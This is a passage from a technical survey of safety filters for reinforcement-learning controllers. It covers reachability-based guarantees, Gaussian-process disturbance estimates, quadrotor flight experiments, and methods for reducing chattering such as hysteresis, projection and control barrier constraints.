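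### Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability

Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin put a reachability-based controller around a reinforcement learner and called the method Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability (GSOLR). In *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (2013), Gillula demonstrated it first on a simulated inverted pendulum and then on a real quadrotor, which had to keep a ground vehicle in its camera's view while building a model of how the vehicle moved.

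In the camera task, failure means losing sight of the vehicle, and the disturbance is the vehicle's own motion. Only the limits on that motion are known in advance, and the safe policy is designed for a vehicle that is trying to escape. The learner improves a prediction instead of a flight controller, but the filter works the same way in either case.

Xiao (2016), in *A Literature Review of Learning and Optimization Methods Applied to Quadrotor Control*, reports that hovering higher was safer but the system learned less. A higher camera sees more ground, so the vehicle takes longer to leave its view, but each pixel covers more ground, which makes the measurements coarser. The experimenters also tried a controller that only learned and one that only maintained safety. GSOLR kept the safety-only controller's guarantee while still learning the vehicle's dynamics.

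The guarantee depended on a disturbance bound that the designer chose in advance and applied everywhere, so the bound had to cover the worst model error anywhere in the state space. A quadrotor, for example, gets extra lift near the floor, and its rotors may behave differently in climbs and descents. A bound wide enough for the worst of these effects reduces the space where the learner can fly, even where the model is accurate.

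In 2012 Gillula and Tomlin let the disturbance bound vary with the state and learned it during flight. While the reinforcement learner ran, a second program estimated the disturbance from the quadrotor's behaviour and periodically recomputed the safe set. The learner had to control altitude, and the controller it found on the real quadrotor outperformed the one they had tuned by hand. They believed this was the first time anyone in robotics had learned worst-case disturbances online to guarantee safety.

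Learning-based model predictive control, a competing method of the same period, used a fixed model to enforce the safety limits and learned corrections only to improve performance. According to Xiao, a quadrotor with this controller caught hand-thrown balls 90% of the time and remained stable when experimenters fed noise into the learned part. The guarantee, however, required a linear model. Fisac and colleagues object that a fixed model restricts exploration if it is cautious and may fail to protect the real system if it is wrong. Learning the safety model avoids both problems but makes safety depend on what the program has learned so far, which may be false.

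### Estimating the disturbance with Gaussian processes

A learned bound needs a measure of its uncertainty. In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues used Gaussian processes to provide one in *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that treats an unknown function as random and assumes that its values at nearby points are similar. Each measurement therefore reduces the uncertainty at the measured state and, to a lesser extent, around it.

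Fisac and colleagues, a group that included Akametalu and Gillula, built their framework on the same method. For vertical flight, their model is

$$\dot h = w,\qquad \dot w = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x),$$

where h is altitude, w is upward speed, u is thrust between 0 and 1, g is −9.8 m/s², and k_T and k₀ are constants measured by running the motors with the craft on a scale. Everything that the model leaves out goes into d(x), an unknown but fixed function of the state. The program measures the craft's acceleration, subtracts what the model predicted, and records the difference as a noisy reading of d at that state.

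Suppose the program has one reading, r, from state x₁. With a prior mean of zero, a covariance function k and noise of variance σₙ², the estimate at any state x has mean and variance

$$\bar d(x)=\frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma_n^2}\,r,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma_n^2}.$$

With more readings, matrices replace the fractions. The disturbance bound is then the interval

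$$\hat D(x)=\big[\bar d(x)-z\,\sigma(x),\;\bar d(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\big],$$

and z = 1.96 gives a 95% chance that d(x) lies inside it. The table shows the result for a reading of −0.8 m/s², a downward push, if the prior standard deviation is 1 m/s² and the noise is 0.2 m/s².

| State | Correlation with x₁ | Estimated d (m/s²) | 95% bound (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ itself | 1 | −0.77 | −1.15 to −0.38 |
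| Fairly close | 0.5 | −0.38 | −2.09 to 1.32 |
| Far away | 0 | 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 |

At the intermediate state, the bound extends lower after the reading than before it, so new data can shrink the safe set as well as enlarge it.

The program computes this interval at every grid point and uses it to solve the HJI inequality. The 95% applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound is right everywhere is lower. If the errors at 25 states were independent, all 25 intervals would be right only 28% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the true probability is higher, but a safe set computed from 95% intervals does not have a 95% guarantee.

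### Safety under a partly wrong model

The filter can remain safe even if the disturbance bound is wrong in much of the state space. The limiting HJI equation requires H(x, ∇V) ≥ 0 at every state, including those deep inside the safe set, so some control always keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the bound. Fisac and colleagues concluded that for every α ≥ 0, the set of states with V(x) ≥ α is invariant, meaning that a system that starts in it can stay in it. The safe set is the case α = 0.

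They then asked where the bound has to be correct. The state can leave one of these sets only through its boundary, where V = α, so a disturbance that exceeds its bound elsewhere cannot carry it out. This gives a sufficient condition for safety:

$$d(x)\in\hat D(x)\ \text{ wherever } V(x)=\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \{x: V(x)\ge\alpha\}\ \text{ is invariant under } \pi^*.$$

The filter needs only one correct level, which need not be the edge of the safe set. Suppose the quadrotor's filter allows for a downdraught of 1.5 m/s², but the real downdraught is 3 m/s² below a height of 0.4 m. Under the ordinary rule, the filter overrides a 3 m/s descent at 1.0 m. The quadrotor is still descending at 1.9 m/s when it reaches the stronger downdraught, and it hits the floor at 1.1 m/s.

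If the filter overrides at V = 0.5 instead, it acts where the bound is correct, because V = h − v²/(2a) in a descent and every state with V = 0.5 therefore has a height of at least 0.5 m. The filter acts at 1.5 m, and the craft stops at 0.5 m without entering the air where the bound is wrong.

This theorem is a worst-case result and does not involve probability. Applying it is harder because the designer cannot choose α without knowing in advance where the model is wrong. Choosing a cautiously large α would leave the learner much less space.

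### Overriding when confidence falls

Fisac and colleagues solved this by checking the model against new measurements during flight. Recomputing V takes seconds or minutes, whereas updating the Gaussian process with a few new readings is quick. Their filter compares the updated estimate with the older bound that V was built on, and it lets the learner act only if

$$V(x)>0\quad\text{and}\quad \text{confidence in the bound}>\text{threshold}.$$

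Otherwise it applies the safe policy, even far inside the safe set. They proposed two measures of confidence, one global and one local.

Global confidence is the probability, given all the data, that some level α between 0 and the current V(x) satisfies the theorem's condition. If the filter takes over when this probability falls to 90%, the system has at least a 90% chance of staying safe forever, because the theorem guarantees safety whenever such a level exists. The probability comes from the Gaussian process, so it may be wrong if the assumed smoothness or noise is wrong.

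It is also hard to compute. A level set contains infinitely many states, and the bound must be right at all of them simultaneously. The program can only check sample points, and the numerical methods of the time could compute the joint probability for only about 25, too few to give much information about several level sets. Fisac and colleagues suggested a lower bound that takes less computation. It evaluates each level separately, with its own 25 points, and uses the best result, but even this could be too slow for a robot's on-board computer.

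Local confidence is the probability that the bound is right at the current state alone, and it has a simple formula. Suppose the bound at some state is ±1 m/s², with a 95% chance of being right. New readings then move the estimated disturbance from 0 to 0.8 m/s² without changing its spread. The chance that the true value lies within ±1 m/s² falls to 65%, so a filter with a 70% threshold would take over.

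When it does, V will not decrease at that moment, with at least the stated probability. Fisac and colleagues proved this, but the result does not cover the next state, where the model may be worse. They call the local rule a heuristic for keeping the system out of unexplored and possibly unsafe regions. It is a guarantee for all time only if the condition of the level-set theorem also holds.

The designer chooses a probability for the original bound and a confidence threshold for overrides. A high probability gives wide intervals and a small safe set, which may be empty. A low probability gives the learner more space but makes later confidence overrides more likely. A threshold close to the original probability triggers overrides on minor deviations, while a lower threshold lets the craft fly further into a region where its model is failing.

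### Three flight experiments

The experiments used two quadrotors in a room where motion-capture cameras measured their full state. An on-board controller handled tilt and sideways movement, so the learner controlled only vertical flight, which has two state variables. The learner used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the controller's settings in the direction that reduces tracking error. A laptop ran both the learner and the filter, which looked up V and the safe action in stored tables. Every in-flight check of the model used the local rule.

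| Experiment | Quadrotor | Learner at the start | Initial bound | Safe set recomputed | Model checked in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from nothing | Pelican | All settings zero | ±1.5 m/s² | No | No |
| Learning the bound | Pelican | Tuned by hand | ±1.5 m/s² | Yes | Yes |
| Fan | Hummingbird (lighter) | Tuned by hand | ±2 m/s² | No | One flight with, one without |

The Pelican had to learn from scratch to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. It started in mid-air with a controller that commanded no thrust, so it fell. A drop from 1.5 m takes just over half a second, which leaves the controller no time to improve. The filter commanded full thrust when the craft reached the edge of the safe set, and the craft slowed and hovered just above the floor.

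For some time the learner had little success, and the filter kept intervening. At about 40 s the learner climbed towards its target and stayed in control for longer. By 60 s it was roughly following the reference, and the filter intervened only during the fast descents. The craft never crashed. The basic worst-case guarantee covers this flight if the true disturbance stayed within ±1.5 m/s² where it mattered.

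In the experiment on learning the bound, the Pelican followed the same reference. After 10 s of flight, the program fitted a Gaussian process to the data and computed a new safe set in about 2 s. The new set was too permissive because there were too few data for an accurate bound. Soon after the switch to it, the measured disturbance repeatedly came close to the edge of its interval. Confidence fell, and the filter kept the craft from following its reference down towards the floor several times.

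The program then used the first 20 s of data to compute another safe set, smaller than the permissive set and larger than the original cautious one. The learner resumed its descents, and low confidence triggered no more overrides. The flight left the original safe set but stayed inside the final one throughout, even before the program had computed it. The confidence check worked as intended, since the bad estimate led to less low-altitude flying instead of a crash, although the guarantee in force was still only local.

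The fan experiment tested a change that no earlier data could have revealed. While the Hummingbird was following a slow up-and-down path, the experimenters switched on a fan at about 45 s. The fan stood on the ground and blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the floor. The craft had to use some of its control effort to stay level and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

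Without the confidence check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. With it, the filter detected the mismatch near the floor, took over and kept the quadrotor out of the affected air for the rest of the flight. Each result comes from a single flight. The fan's position also suited the method, because the model was still accurate higher in the room and there could therefore be a level of V at which the theorem's condition held. A gust that filled the whole room might have left no such level and no safe place to retreat to.

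The fan also violated the theory's assumption that d is a fixed function of the state, because it changed d over time. Readings from before 45 s still affected the estimate afterwards. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old readings gradually lose influence.

### Errors that depend on the control, and larger systems

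Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, criticise the Gaussian-process method on two grounds. The first is that it assumes the error does not depend on the control input, which is often false for robot arms and other common machines. Fisac and colleagues had called a related assumption, that control and disturbance simply add, a convenience that their theory could easily do without. But their estimate of d still depends only on the state.

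In the earlier example, a payload weighing a tenth as much as the quadrotor reduces its acceleration in proportion to thrust, by 0.9 m/s² in a hover and 1.4 m/s² at full thrust. A program that had gathered its data in gentle flight would underestimate the loss at full thrust, which is the command the filter relies on in an emergency.

They also object to the amount of computation needed to recompute V on a grid. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) makes the same point about these frameworks and calls a direct computation for its own ten-dimensional model intractable. At 81 grid points per axis, two more state variables would have lengthened the Pelican's update from two seconds to more than three and a half hours. Shih and colleagues instead trained one safe policy for a range of masses and other physical constants, then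 simulated it forward during operation to judge whether the current state was safe. They tested this only in simulation, on systems including an eight-dimensional quadrotor and a three-link arm.

### How the overrides affected the learner

Fisac and colleagues wanted the filter to return control to the learner as soon as possible. This caused chattering near the edge of the safe set in the flight that began with an untrained controller.

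They also observed that the overrides slowed learning. Their algorithm was on-policy, so it improved a controller using the results of that controller's own commands. While the filter had control, the measurements recorded the effects of full thrust and contained little information about the learner's settings. Learning sped up once the craft had climbed away from the floor and the learner kept control for longer. Nobody could measure how much the overrides had delayed learning, because the same learner without a filter would have crashed at once.

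Akametalu traces both problems to the separation of the two tasks. The learner's objective contains nothing about safety, so nothing discourages it from returning to the edge. The remedy he tried was to give the learner a cost that rises as V falls,

$$C_S(x,u)=C(x,u)-\chi\log V(x),$$

where C is the ordinary tracking cost and χ sets the weight of the safety term. The logarithm changes little while V is large and grows without limit as V approaches zero. The filter stays in place, so safety doesn't depend on the learner's response to this cost.

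Akametalu tested the idea in a simulation of a cart that must swing up a pole and balance it without leaving a one-metre track. The motor could push with up to 25 N, the disturbance with up to 5 N, and the target was 0.25 m from the centre. With χ = 0.002, the safety term was weak over most of the track. Its slope matched the position cost's slope at the start (0.25 m from the target) only where V was below a centimetre. In runs of 100 s, the learner without the safety term switched to and from the safe policy more often and took longer to complete the task.

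## Chattering and gentler forms of override, 2012–2026

With a safety term in its cost, the learner reaches the edge of the safe set less often, but each visit still ends in an abrupt switch, and one switch leads to the next. In the quadrotor example, the craft is 1.0 m above the floor and descending at 3 m/s, so V = 0 and the filter commands full thrust. In the strongest downdraught the designer allowed for, full thrust only holds V at zero, but in still air it raises V at 1 m/s and the learner soon regains control.

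Suppose the air is still and the learner switches the motors off whenever it has control. V then falls at 3 × (9.8/4.5 + 1) ≈ 9.5 m/s. If the filter checks V every 20 ms, V rises by 0.02 m in one step of full thrust and falls by 0.19 m in one step of free fall. The table shows the craft's progress from the first override.

| Time (s) | Height (m) | Descent speed (m/s) | V (m) | In control until the next row |
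|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0 | Filter |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 2.9 | 0.02 | Learner |
| 0.04 | 0.88 | 3.1 | −0.17 | Filter |
| 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.01 | Learner |
| 0.28 | 0.31 | 2.0 | −0.11 | Filter |
| 0.57 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.01 | Contact with the floor |

The craft touches the floor in still air, although uninterrupted full thrust would have stopped it at 0.25 m. Two 20 ms learner steps use up that margin.

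A filter that evaluates the proposed action prevents this crash, but it still alternates between full thrust and motors off. From the same start, it holds full thrust for 0.18 s, lets one motors-off command through, holds full thrust for another 0.14 s, then lets the next one through.

Checking more often would reduce the overshoot but increase the number of switches. In the limit, V would stay at zero, with full thrust about 90% of the time and free fall for the rest. The average braking would be exactly 4.5 m/s², the same as in the worst downdraught, so the learner would use up all the extra braking available in still air.

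### Four causes

Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, worked out when a switching controller chatters. Their controller has a performance mode, which allows any command, including one from a reinforcement learner, and a safety mode, which prescribes a command for each state. If the arithmetic is exact and the disturbance is always the worst case, the controller does not chatter, because the prescribed command makes the state slide along the edge of the safe set. Real systems depart from these conditions in several ways, so chattering can still occur.

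- The disturbance is milder than the designer assumed. V then rises during an override and the learner regains control. Kaynama and colleagues show that a disturbance which alternates between pushing the state inwards and outwards can make the controller switch as fast as the disturbance itself does. The disturbance that is worst for safety is therefore not the worst for chattering.
- The filter checks the state at intervals. Between checks, the state overshoots the edge in both directions.
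- Measurements and arithmetic contain errors. In the strongest downdraught V should stay at zero, but an altimeter that reads 1 cm too high makes it look positive, and the learner gets a step that it should not have. Rounding errors have the same effect in a simulation.
- The learner keeps proposing the same unsafe action. A policy that depends only on the current state will switch the motors off again at the same height and speed, however often the filter has just intervened. If it levelled off instead, the alternation would end. Training the learner with the filter present can change what it proposes near the edge.

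A better model does not remove chattering. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) deliberately used a very accurate model of a cart balancing a pole, and a standard filter still chattered.

### Why chattering can be dangerous

Chattering is uncomfortable for passengers and hard on motors. It can also undermine the safety guarantee, which depends on the model and a bound on the model's error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that engineers may have measured both using commands that change more slowly, so rapid switching can take the system outside the conditions in which the bound holds.

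For example, the quadrotor model assumes that full thrust is available at once. If the rotors need 50 ms to spin up and the command changes every 20 ms, they never reach full thrust, and the craft brakes less than the calculation of V assumed. The override can then fail even if one sustained command would have worked.

### Raised thresholds and hysteresis

The simplest way to allow for the time between checks is to override at V ≤ ε instead of V ≤ 0. The margin ε has to cover the most that V can fall between two checks. For the quadrotor at 3 m/s, with the motors off in the strongest downdraught, this drop is 0.22 m for a 20 ms step, and it rises with speed. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, used ε = 0.05 on a small wheeled robot moving at 0.3 m/s, with a grid spacing of 2 cm. They also suggest checking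 more often near the edge of the safe set or computing V for the discrete-time system directly.

A raised threshold preserves safety under sampling and small errors, since the safe policy can hold V at any level, but the alternation moves to the new level. It also reduces the usable space. With ε = 0.22 m, the quadrotor could no longer hover at 0.1 m, the lower target in the first of the 2019 flights.

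Using two thresholds reduces switching. The filter takes over when V falls to the lower threshold and returns control to the learner only when V reaches the upper one. This is called hysteresis, and room thermostats use it too. The gap between the thresholds must be larger than the amount V can fall in one step under the learner. Otherwise V can drop from the upper threshold past the lower one in a single step, and the second threshold does little to reduce switching.

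Suppose the quadrotor's thresholds are 0.22 m and 0.52 m. In still air, braking from 3 m/s raises V by only 0.25 m, so the craft stops and then climbs 5 cm before the learner regains control. One long override replaces many short ones, but the filter is no longer least-restrictive, because for part of each override it blocks actions that would have been safe.

### Minimum times in control

A timer can also limit the switching rate, but the two controllers need different treatment. Holding the safe policy longer than necessary only loses the learner time and data, because V does not decrease under that policy while the disturbance stays within its bound.

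Guaranteeing the learner a minimum time in control is unsafe. V falls by 1.25 m in 0.1 s if the motors are off and the descent starts at 3 m/s in the strongest downdraught. A filter that guaranteed the learner 0.1 s would therefore have to wait until V was at least 1.25 m before handing over control at that speed. Kaynama and colleagues rejected the usual rule of a minimum time in every mode because it does not ensure safety with their controller.

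de Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, studied a related problem in which a supervisor chooses among several learned policies, each of which heads for its own goal. Their simplest case is a point on a line with goals at −1 and 1. The obvious rule selects the policy with the higher value. When they added a measurement error of ±0.3 that changed sign every 0.05 s, points that started near the middle jittered there and reached neither goal.

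Their supervisor sets a new timer at every switch. It simulates the chosen policy for up to 0.5 s and looks for the first moment when another policy would be better by a set fraction, 10% in this example. It cannot switch again until that moment, or until 0.5 s has passed if it finds none. With the same measurement error, every starting point they tried now led to a goal.

In a second simulation, with four goals on a plane, a fixed timer of 0.5 s worked for most starting points but could trap the system between two regions. With the adaptive timer, the system reached a goal each time. The paper proves that bounded noise cannot cause chattering if the noise is small enough and each policy reliably reaches its own goal.

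This setting has no failure set, and any of the policies can safely run for half a second. A learning controller may not be safe for that long, so the method does not solve switching between the learner and the safe policy. It is better suited to cases where the safe policy has two good options. In front of a pillar, V is the same for swerving left and swerving right, and noise that reverses the choice at every check could keep a robot heading straight for the pillar. Borquez and colleagues simulated a car at such a crease in V and computed the gradient from one side only. The car swerved safely whichever side they used, provided the program kept using the same one.

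### Choosing the nearest safe action

A filter can also change the action that it applies in an override. Instead of the safe policy, it can apply the safe action nearest to the learner's choice:

$$u^{\text{filter}}=\arg\min_{u}\,\|u-u^{\text{learner}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_d \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,d)\ge 0 .$$

This is a projection onto the permitted set g(x) that Tomlin and colleagues had defined for the boundary. If the control enters f linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve many times a second. Projection preserves the guarantee and the learner's full freedom inside the safe set, but it takes computing time and lacks the extra safety that the strongest action would bring.

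The benefit of projection depends on the system. In the quadrotor's descent, where V is below l, full thrust is just enough to keep V from decreasing in the strongest downdraught. Full thrust is therefore the only permitted action, so projection makes no difference.

A filter has more freedom in choosing a control where V equals l. For example, a car driving alongside a wide round obstacle can follow its edge with a moderate turn. The safe policy would turn away as sharply as possible, while a projection filter can choose the moderate turn.

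### Limiting how fast V may fall

To soften the override in the quadrotor's case, the filter has to act before the boundary. Borquez and colleagues add a term to the constraint:

$$\min_d \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,d)\ \ge\ -\gamma\,V(x),\qquad \gamma\ge 0 .$$

V can now fall, but only at a rate that shrinks as it nears zero. In continuous time it stays at or above V(0)e^(−γt), so it never reaches zero if it starts positive. For the quadrotor, the constraint becomes a minimum thrust, u ≥ 6 − 4.5γV/v. The table gives this minimum, as net upward acceleration in m/s², for a descent at 3 m/s. A value of 0 means thrust equals weight, and −9.8 means the motors are off.

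| Height (m) | V (m) | γ = 1 per second | γ = 4 per second | γ = 20 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 3.0 | −9.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 5.6 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 5.85 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The required thrust rises steadily to its maximum, so the command does not jump at the boundary. In still air, the craft brakes 1.5 m/s² harder than in the worst case, which adds v/3 to the rate of change of V. This gain balances the permitted loss at V = v/(3γ), or 0.25 m for γ = 4 at 3 m/s. The filter holds a learner that keeps pushing downwards near that distance from the edge, and the distance shrinks as the craft slows. The command does not alternate.

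The constraint comes from control barrier functions, which engineers usually design by hand. Such a function is zero or positive on a chosen safe region, and at every state in that region, some control must satisfy an inequality of this form. If the function is badly chosen, limits on the control can make the inequality impossible to satisfy. Borquez and colleagues proved that V avoids this problem wherever it is differentiable. The safe policy satisfies the constraint for every γ ≥ 0, so a designer can change γ during operation without recomputing V.

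They compared three filters: the ordinary switching rule, projection at the boundary, and the constraint with γ. In one test, a simulated blimp flew among spherical obstacles at a forward speed of 2 m/s, with a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s and a controller that did not account for the obstacles. The two filters that acted only at the boundary let the blimp clip the obstacles slightly, because of the finite grid and time step. The constraint kept the blimp clear at both γ = 4 and γ = 0.75, but at 0.75 the blimp took a winding, inefficient route.

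In the test on the wheeled robot, all three filters avoided collisions. The switching and projection filters used the raised threshold of 0.05, while the constraint with γ needed no threshold because it applies at every step. The switching filter needed the least computation but forced the sharpest possible turns. Projection reduced control effort and jerkiness. The constraint with γ kept the robot further from the obstacles. The smaller, more cautious setting, γ = 0.5, kept it furthest away but took more effort and gave jerkier control than γ = 2.

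Borquez and colleagues recommend a high γ, which gives most of the benefit with little tuning. This advice depends on short time steps. They used γ = 50 in a simulated rocket landing with steps of half a millisecond, over which the constraint lets the value V fall by up to 2.5%. With steps of 20 ms, the same γ would let V fall to zero in one step.

### Control barrier-value functions

Another approach builds γ into the value function. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, use this control barrier-value function, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Jason Choi and colleagues. Without a disturbance, and with s for the time from now, it is

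$$V_\gamma(x,\tau)=\sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{0\le s\le\tau}\ e^{\gamma s}\,l\big(x(s)\big).$$

The factor e^(γs) enlarges later margins, so a narrow escape some time from now lowers the value less than an equally narrow one now. The factor is always positive and cannot change a sign, so V_γ ≥ 0 describes the same safe set as V ≥ 0. The filter then applies the action nearest to the learner's that satisfies

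$$-\frac{\partial V_\gamma}{\partial\tau}+\nabla V_\gamma\cdot f(x,u)\ \ge\ -\gamma\,V_\gamma .$$

V_γ solves an equation like the one for V, with γV_γ added to the second entry:

$$\min\Big\{\,l-V_\gamma,\ \ H(x,\nabla V_\gamma)-\frac{\partial V_\gamma}{\partial\tau}+\gamma V_\gamma\Big\}=0 .$$

Some action therefore always satisfies the constraint. Where V_γ is below l, however, the second entry is zero, so the best action only just satisfies the constraint and worse ones violate it. For the quadrotor descending at 3 m/s, with the usual worst-case braking and γ = 4, V_γ equals the height down to 1.09 m. The learner is free above that height and must apply full thrust below it. With γ = 1, full thrust is required below 3.0 m.

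In this example, the control barrier-value function moves the switch to a higher altitude but leaves it just as abrupt. A designer who wants a gradual response can compute the function with one γ and enforce the constraint with a larger one. Borquez and colleagues in effect do this with plain V, which corresponds to γ = 0.

Dallas and colleagues tested a learned version on a real car with a human driver, on an oval track with 12 m turns. With γ = 0.1, the filter changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians and cut the motor torque by more than 1,200 Nm before the turns. The car slowed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s and stayed within the track edges. In a simulation of one turn, the driver's commands without the filter took the car off the track. Each calculation took about 3 ms.

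### Mixing the two commands

Kaynama and colleagues avoid both switching and optimisation by averaging. In the notation used here, their rule is

$$u=(1-b)\,u^{\text{learner}}+b\,\pi^*(x),$$

where the weight b is 0 deep inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. The command is then continuous at the edge, apart from any jumps in the learner's own output. They describe the rule as a heuristic for reducing the switching while maintaining safety. The state approaches the edge without crossing it, so it takes a larger numerical error to cause a switch, and a mild disturbance only keeps the state further away.

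If the control enters the dynamics linearly, this rule limits how fast V can fall, as the γ constraint does. Let b = 1 − V/ε for V between 0 and ε, and suppose the learner can lower V at a rate of at most L. The safe policy does not lower V, so the mixture lowers it at a rate of at most LV/ε, which corresponds to γ = L/ε. For the quadrotor at 3 m/s, L is 10.5 m/s in the strongest downdraught, so ε = 0.5 m gives γ = 21 per second.

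Averaging takes almost no computation, but it changes the learner's command even when that command is safe. For example, a learner that is already braking adequately still gets extra thrust. Averaging can also combine two good actions into a bad one. If the learner swerves right to avoid a pillar and the safe policy swerves left, an equal mixture drives straight ahead until the safe policy's weight grows.

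### Planning several corrections at once

All these filters account only for the present correction, so they can make a small change now that leads to a large one soon after. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues addressed this in a predictive safety filter, which has no value function. At each step it plans a short trajectory that satisfies the limits and ends in a known safe set. The standard version picks the plan whose first command is nearest to the controller's. Theirs simulates the controller's next M commands and minimises the total correction to them, with less weight on later ones.

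They flew a small quadrotor five times with each filter. The flight controller tried to follow a path extending 1.5 m to either side, while the filter had to keep the craft within 0.75 m. The table gives averages for flights of 497 steps. The second column is their measure of how much the commands change from step to step.

| Filter | Change in commands (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected |
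|---|---|---|---|
| None (breaks the limits) | 2.59 | – | – |
| One step | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty on changing the command | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Two steps | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

Planning over ten steps reduced the oscillation near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened more than twice as often, but more gently. The version with a penalty also smoothed the flight, but such a penalty alters rapid commands even when they are safe. In the cart simulation, planning over ten steps took 60% longer than planning over one.

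The method works only if the filter can query the controller in advance, so it cannot be used with a human pilot. The filter can query a policy that is still in training, although the policy's next update may make the prediction slightly wrong.

### Barrier constraints on the safety critic

Constraints on ∇V require a formula for the dynamics. The safety critic can take over that role, because its value already reflects the next state. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, choose the action nearest to the learner's that satisfies

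$$\min_d Q(x,u,d)\ \ge\ \beta\big(V(x)\big),\qquad \beta(r)\le r .$$

Here Q(x,u,d) is the critic's value for one particular disturbance, and the increasing function β, with β(0) = 0, sets how much of V must remain after one step. If β(V) = 0.92V and each step lasts 20 ms, V falls no faster than it would with γ = 4. Replacing the right-hand side with zero gives the ordinary check on the proposed action. They proved that an exact critic permits at least one action at every state in the safe set. Oh and others had published a form without the disturbance in 2025, in a human-centred filter for assisting drivers in motor racing.

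Finding the worst disturbance d for every candidate action would take too long, so a second neural network supplies it. This weakens the guarantee, because the proof then covers only disturbance policies close to the learned one, and only if the learned policy is the worst of them.

The new filter was tested on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. An adversary could push any point of the robot's body with up to 50 N, and a trial failed if a corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 100% of the time with the new filter, 38% with a switching filter and 16% with no filter. The switching filter also chattered so much that the robot often made little progress. Fifty successes in 50 trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

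In *Deep QP Safety Filter*, Kim and Kim (2026) learn V and its rate of change from data and solve a quadratic program with a constraint like Borquez and colleagues'. A higher gain on V lets the learner accelerate and brake harder. With approximate networks, the program sometimes has no solution, and the filter then applies the action predicted to raise V fastest. Over a million calls on each trained system, this happened in 0.23% of calls on a simulated hopping robot and never on three simple systems.

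### Abrupt or gradual

Fisac and colleagues preferred the strongest safe action because the model might be wrong. To test that reasoning on the quadrotor, suppose the real downdraught is 3 m/s², twice the assumed bound, and the learner descends at a steady 3 m/s until the filter intervenes.

| Filter | Height at which it intervenes (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full thrust at V = 0 | 1.0 | Hits the floor at 1.7 m/s |
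| Constraint with γ = 4, then full thrust once V = 0 | 1.5 | Hits the floor at 1.4 m/s |
| Full thrust at V = 0.5 | 1.5 | Stops at floor level |

The gradual filter does better than the ordinary switching filter because it starts earlier. It does worse than an abrupt filter that starts at the same height, because it brakes less than it could early in the descent. When the model may be inaccurate, an early, abrupt override gives the most protection.

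Gradual filters avoid the rapid commands that can make the model inaccurate. They also make smaller changes to the learner's actions and leave it partly in control in a region where a raised threshold would override it completely. Errors in a learned V do less harm if the filter starts to respond well before V reaches zero. Oh and colleagues attribute the switching filter's poor result on the four-legged robot to a late override, which made the network's errors worse.

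That experiment does not separate the benefit of acting gradually from the benefit of acting early, because the switching filter had no raised threshold. A filter can also combine the two approaches by limiting how fast V falls in ordinary operation and applying the full safe policy when V drops below a small positive threshold or when new measurements contradict the model.

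## Safety value functions learned by reinforcement, 2019–2026

All the filters described so far need V or a substitute for it, and a grid can hold V for only five or six state variables. A walking robot needs 30 to 50, according to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning could already handle systems of that size by training neural networks on simulated experience, but engineers could not apply it directly to safety because it optimises the wrong quantity.

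An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the sum of its rewards, but safety depends on the worst moment of a trajectory. Suppose the reward at each step is the margin l. A flight with margins of 5, 5, −1 and 5 m scores 14, and a flight that stays at 1 m for all four steps scores only 4, but only the second avoids the failure set. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) keeps the learning algorithms but replaces the sum with the minimum margin along the trajectory.

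### The discounted safety Bellman equation

In discrete time, dynamic programming gives

$$V(x)=\min\big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V(x^{+})\,\big\}.$$

A program can use this equation as an update by evaluating the right side with its current guess for V and taking the result as the next guess. If the first guess is l, each sweep lengthens the horizon by one step, as on a grid. But a neural network starts from arbitrary values, and this equation has the same false constant solutions as the HJI inequality. For example, if the lowest margin is −1 and the network's first guess is −5 everywhere, the update leaves that guess unchanged.

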